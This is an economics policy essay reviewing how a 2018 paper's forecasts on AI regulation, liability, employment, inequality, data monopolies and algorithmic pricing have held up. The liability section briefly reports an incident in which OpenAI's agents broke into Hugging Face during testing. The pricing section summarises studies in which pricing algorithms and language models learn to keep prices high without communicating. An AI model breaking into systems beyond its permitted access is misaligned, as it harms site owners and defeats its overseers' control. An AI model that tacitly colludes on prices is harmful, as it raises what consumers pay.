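The EU, which did most to spread strict rules, is now loosening some of them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The changes to the AI Act have been law since July 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they postpone the rules for many high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, to December 2027, and for others to August 2028, but leave the obligations in place.

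The changes to privacy law are still proposals. On October 21, 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. The position would let firms use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Developers often rely on this ground already, although its legality is disputed, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. The privacy campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in its response, *AI*. The member states did keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen, citing Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and negotiations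 will follow.

This only partly fits the theory of a race to the bottom, though it looks like the start of one. The GDPR covers any firm that serves people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, so American developers would also benefit from looser rules. European firms would gain more only because more of their customers are in Europe. The change may speed up AI adoption in Europe, but it is a poor way for the EU to overtake its rivals.

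### Liability

"Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a self-driving car crash for which the sensor maker, the telecommunications provider, the car maker and the AI software firm might each be liable. If nobody knows which of them will have to pay, all four may hesitate to invest. Suppose a crash leads to a $1 million claim. If each firm sets aside the full amount, the four together hold $4 million to cover a $1 million loss.

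Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb add that who is liable affects which technology people use. If self-driving cars are safer, stricter liability for makers of ordinary cars would speed up the switch to them, while extra liability for self-driving cars alone would slow it.

Liability can be heavy even when it is clear. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, knew of only two large studies of whether heavy liability discourages invention, as many people assume. Both found that, on average, higher liability went with more invention. Viscusi and Moore showed in 1993 that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also did more research relative to their size. This is only a correlation, and firms with novel products may need more of both. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study used a better comparison. It found that patents for medical devices fell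 when American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Liability makes risky devices less attractive, but it also makes doctors more willing to pay for devices that prevent injuries, and the second effect seems to have been larger.

Galasso and Luo's 2019 paper describes a case in which liability risk discouraged innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its product, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These companies earned little from implants and had a lot to lose, so many stopped supplying implant makers of any kind. Even excluding jaw and breast implants, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of new devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. In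 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that played no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

AI has a similar supply chain, in which a few developers sell general-purpose models to many smaller firms. If a startup's medical product failed and the startup went bankrupt, its customers might sue the developer, and the developer might then stop serving medical startups. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. But the exemption Congress gave to suppliers would suit AI less well. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas the developer of a model may be the only company able to correct the model's faults, and an exemption would remove a reason to correct them.

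In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) examined 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits. The sued firms introduced about 40% fewer new products in the categories under litigation, usually for around seven years. Introductions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the firms' patenting and other product lines didn't suffer.

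Devices that firms introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe problems. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because products that attract mass lawsuits are unusually bad and the next ones are likely to be closer to average. But the firms also appeared to put more resources into safety technology, which chance wouldn't explain.

Discrimination raises a different liability problem. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out that a biased algorithm is easier to audit than a biased person. An investigator can submit the same loan application to an algorithm thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name, which isn't possible with a bank manager. The method also works on a language model, though the investigator has to submit each version several times because the answers vary.

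However, evidence that helps an investigator can also help someone who sues. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, found that hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic records in states whose rules made such records easier to use in court. A bank might keep human loan officers for the same reason, even if they were more biased than the algorithm. Limits on data can also discourage adoption. Goldfarb and Trefler note that some American states restrict insurers' use of facts such as race or religion. Other data can reveal the same facts indirectly, so insurers may have to give up AI for simpler methods.

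The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026 in which Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The self-driving car example gives some support to the Socialists and Greens. Companies can still be liable without the directive, but national courts must decide who pays, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect that kind of uncertainty to deter investment.

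The EU's product liability rules fill part of the gap. They date from 1985, and the EU last updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the new version into national law by December 9, 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose agent made bad trades would have no obvious company to claim against, unlike someone hurt by a self-driving car.

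Product rules are also a poor fit for AI that nobody has sold yet. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

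### When slower adoption is worth it

Goldfarb has applied the authors' general outlook to Canada's Bill C-27, which was introduced in 2022 and would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses and created its first general AI law. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. The show notes for *AI at the Margins*, Business Data Lab's podcast interview with Goldfarb, list the bill as an example of "the risks of overregulation" and summarise his message as a warning that Canada must act now or fall behind. In 2017 he and Trefler were more neutral. They took no position on the right amount of privacy and thought economists would find the question difficult.

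Falling behind does real harm, but a rule's benefits can outweigh that harm. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR costs €18.1 billion a year, which is about €40 for each person in the EU. If people value the protection at more than that, the law's benefits exceed its estimated cost, although the estimate leaves out any lost innovation. Demirer and colleagues didn't put a value on privacy, and Miller and Tucker didn't weigh its benefits against the lower use of electronic medical records.

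Adoption figures can't show whether a rule is good, because good and bad rules can both reduce use. The kinds of use that disappeared are more informative. After Vitek's bankruptcy, the United States lost many implants that had nothing to do with the faulty ones, so most of that loss was waste. In a later study of mass lawsuits, Galasso and Luo found that firms held back only the kinds of product under dispute, and that the devices they went on to sell were safer.

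## What the paper expected for jobs, inequality and competition, and what has happened

Agrawal and colleagues expected people to keep finding work in the long run, but thought the transition could be hard. They drew on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks. When machines take over some tasks, firms need fewer people for those tasks. But output also becomes cheaper, which leaves customers with more to spend, and growth creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

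In a simple version of the model, workers' share of national income, *s*, equals the share of tasks they do. The average wage is then *w* = *sY*/*L*, where *Y* is national income and *L* is the number of workers. If automation cuts *s* from 60% to 57%, the average wage rises only if national income grows by more than 5.3%. A machine that is far cheaper than the people it replaces might raise income that much, but one that is only slightly cheaper probably won't. New tasks for people push *s* back up.

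This version assumes that everybody moves to a new task immediately. In practice, the losers and winners are often different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming, which few translators can take up within a few months, rose by 24%.

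### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most closely watched evidence on jobs. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up the work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

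Some of this could come from young people choosing different careers. Someone who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers one figure and raises the other, although no job has disappeared. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because total employment in this age group fell by about 2% while it grew in every older group.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates wouldn't produce that pattern, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

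Brynjolfsson and colleagues still don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, which is the main point of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they do the calculation.

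Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a more direct test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had fared since chatbots arrived. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots didn't account for the decline.

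This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, though the data stop two years ago and the tools have improved a lot since. The comparison would also miss an effect that reached both kinds of firm. For example, managers who haven't bought AI might still put off hiring a junior accountant because they expect to need fewer soon.

American résumé data point the other way. AI World describes a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, in which junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment kept growing. But the study counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements measure real use well. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France fell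 more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms reporting heavy AI use did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

If young people are missing out on these jobs, more of them might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using the official US household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

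Both American findings can be right, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer counts as employed whether they took a job in a shop or found a good job in a less exposed field. AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, and the evidence that it has reduced entry-level hiring is suggestive but unsettled. If it has, the transition is partly hurting people who haven't started work yet. Programs for displaced workers usually begin with a layoff, so they would miss these people.

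### Retraining and the speed of adoption

Gans and his critics argued about whether to respond to uncertain harms with delay. Another argument for delay applies even if everyone knows exactly what AI will do, because people can retrain only so fast. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, models displaced workers who enter a retraining system with limited capacity.

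As an invented example, suppose AI displaces a million people and training programs can take 100,000 a year. If the displacement takes ten years, nobody waits for a place. If it takes two, 800,000 people are waiting at the end of the second year, and the average wait is four years. Those who wait may lose their skills or give up on work, so the economy that adopts AI faster can end up permanently worse off. A country with better retraining can adopt AI faster without this harm.

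*Inefficient Automation* adds that displaced workers can't easily borrow to get through years of low income. Firms ignore this, so they automate too quickly, and the government should slow them down even if it cares only about efficiency. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) projects that if AI adoption reached the scale of past automation by 2030, wages in exposed occupations would fall sharply and then recover gradually. The recovery would be slow partly because the jobs that displaced workers could most easily move into are often exposed too.

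Firms that automate may also reduce one another's sales. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $10,000, but the worker then spends less, which costs that firm and nine others $2,000 each. Each firm gains $8,000 from its own decision, but if all ten replace a worker, each saves $10,000 and loses $20,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches this result when displaced workers don't fully recover their income. If they move to better-paid work, automation raises demand instead. The argument is weaker for a whole economy than for ten firms, because owners and AI suppliers spend some of the money saved, and a central bank can cut interest rates when demand falls.

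Adding training places doesn't always help workers displaced by AI. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire* describes research by Emadi in which extra training capacity can speed up automation and leave the training system more crowded. This happens only when displaced workers all need the same training, too few people are left doing the old work, and a small rise in labor costs is enough to speed up adoption.

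All of these results come from models, and the employment data so far don't show large numbers of displaced workers waiting for new jobs. *Inefficient Automation* also assumes that the government can't fully relieve workers' borrowing problems without slowing automation. A country that pays generous benefits during retraining has less reason to slow AI down. Where benefits are poor and hard to improve quickly, the case for delay is much stronger than the 2018 paper allowed.

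### Inequality

Agrawal and colleagues gave two reasons to expect more inequality. AI might be a skill-biased technology, as computers had been, raising the pay of more educated workers relative to others. It might also increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and capital belongs mostly to people who are already well off. In the task model, capital's share rises whenever *s* falls, even if wages rise.

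Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cited 2016 figures from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers to show who was at risk. The Council put the chance of automation at 83% for low-wage jobs, 31% for middle-wage jobs and 4% for high-wage jobs. It took its estimates from Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They had worked with machine learning experts to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to extend those judgments to 702.

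That ranking fits language models badly. Eloundou and colleagues, whose exposure ratings Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, found that better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Exposure isn't the same as displacement, and better robots could still make the old figures look right. But so far, those who may have lost out are young office workers, many of them graduates, rather than warehouse staff.

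Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb considered whether AI might narrow pay gaps. Doctors and other experts earn a lot partly because they are good at prediction, so AI prediction could reduce their advantage. They judged this unlikely, but it seems to be happening within some jobs. A briefing by Brookings (2026), an American think tank, describes a field study in which a generative AI tool helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices gained much more and top performers gained little. An experiment with writing tasks also found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

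AI can narrow the gap between workers in the same job without narrowing the gap across the economy. Suppose a novice resolves 10 issues a day and an expert 20, and AI raises the novice's output to 13 while leaving the expert's unchanged. The expert now resolves about one and a half times as many issues as the novice, down from twice as many. But if customers still have only 30 issues a day, the firm needs fewer staff hours, and the easiest way to save money is not to hire the next novice. The workers it keeps are more equal, but the person it didn't hire earns nothing there.

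The effect on pay also depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. Brookings notes that if AI does the simple parts, the remaining work demands more expertise, which can raise experts' pay and leave fewer openings for beginners. If it does the hard parts, more people can do the job and competition may push wages down. Satellite navigation had this effect on taxi driving, where knowing the streets used to be a scarce skill.

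Evidence on wages across the economy is thin. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that heavy AI use reduced real wage growth by 6.7% after 2023. The reduction was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and there was no significant effect at the top. That would support the 2018 forecast, but Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an asset manager, and their results conflict with better data. They find lower pay growth and no effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find changes in employment rather than base pay, and Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on Danish wages. There is also no good evidence yet on the share of income going to capital. Workers' share of American income was already falling in the 2000s, so a further decline wouldn't be enough to show that AI was the cause.

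The authors have become less certain. In the 2024 article version of *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Goldfarb wrote that economic models leave no ambiguity about whether there will be jobs, but "substantial ambiguity" about inequality. This view fits the evidence better than the 2018 forecast.

*Genius on Demand* gives a reason to worry about a different group, the routine knowledge workers whom AI might displace in the long run. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, these workers can only apply what is already known, with some uncertainty, and they are useful because geniuses are scarce. If AI makes genius plentiful, there is less reason to accept their less reliable answers. They could still find jobs outside knowledge work, so the result is compatible with Goldfarb's confidence about employment, but it gives no reassurance about what those jobs would pay.

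Agrawal and colleagues briefly discuss a tax on robots and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) as possible remedies. A robot tax would reduce inequality by taking money from the owners of machines, but it would also slow adoption by discouraging firms from buying them. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that the tax is worthwhile only while some routine workers are still too far into their careers to switch. A basic income wouldn't slow adoption in the same way, but it is expensive. A budget of $100 billion provides $5,000 each for 20 million poor people, or less than $400 each for 260 million adults. Goolsbee warned in the Toronto volume that, for a given budget, a basic income would probably move money away from the very poor.

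### Whether a lead in data becomes a monopoly

Data has diminishing returns. Agrawal and colleagues cite the statistical rule that the accuracy of a prediction improves with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose a shop wants to estimate what share of its customers will buy a product, and the true share is half. With 2,500 records, the typical error is one percentage point. With 10,000 it is half a point, and with 40,000 it is a quarter of a point. A company with a huge amount of data may therefore predict only slightly better than a rival with much less.

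A slight advantage in data can still grow into a large one if customers choose the better product. Suppose two free search engines start with 11,000 and 9,000 records, and each new user adds a record. If the one with more records attracts 90% of the next 20,000 users, it will have 29,000 records and the other will have 11,000.

| Stage | Leader's records | Challenger's records | Leader's error (points) | Challenger's error (points) |
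|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11,000 | 9,000 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| After 20,000 more users | 29,000 | 11,000 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The difference in accuracy between the two engines has grown from 0.05 points to 0.18. If this continued, both engines would eventually become so accurate that the difference would shrink again, but the challenger might be out of business by then. The danger is greatest where customers can switch freely and notice small differences. If they don't notice them, the square-root rule protects competition.

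For language models, the returns to data diminish even faster. The estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, imply that halving the part of a model's error due to limited training text takes about 12 times as much text. OpenAI had no search engine, shop or social network to supply it with customer records, but it launched ChatGPT before Google launched its rival product. OpenAI had trained its models largely on published text, using computing power from Microsoft.

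Computing power and money now matter at least as much as customer data. Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, so if it comes to $1 billion, a company with 100 million users has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. But a newcomer with rich investors can rent chips, whereas nobody can quickly buy ten years of a rival's customer records. Very well-funded companies can therefore enter the industry fairly easily, but almost nobody else can. Privacy rules that cost small firms relatively more make it even harder for them to compete.

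The companies that rent out the computing power also sell AI. According to Brookings, competition regulators have warned that developers of large models could reinforce their control over computing, cloud services, data and distribution. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' own cloud services. The 2018 paper focused on data and did not cover this connection, which could let a few cloud companies profit whichever developer succeeds.

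### Algorithms that set prices

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb called it speculative that pricing algorithms might learn to collude. The evidence that they can is now much stronger. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms whose algorithms learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The algorithms couldn't communicate and hadn't been programmed to cooperate, but they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, which made the undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

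Those algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a very stable market to learn this, so there was reason to doubt that it would happen in real markets. Language models appear to need far fewer rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices and found that they quickly settled on high prices. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high those prices were.

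Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose by 9% on average at stations that adopted it and had competitors nearby, but not at stations with no local competition. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had raised margins just by helping stations respond better to customers, the isolated stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. But the researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

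Enforcers have focused on a simpler problem, in which competitors give their data to the same company. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using competing landlords' private information. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' private data to recommend current rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. A California law restricting shared pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026.

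These measures wouldn't do much about the collusion that Calvano and colleagues found, because their algorithms shared no data and had no common supplier. Under American antitrust law, collusion is generally illegal only if competitors agreed to it, and two petrol stations that separately buy pricing software and let it learn may never make such an agreement.
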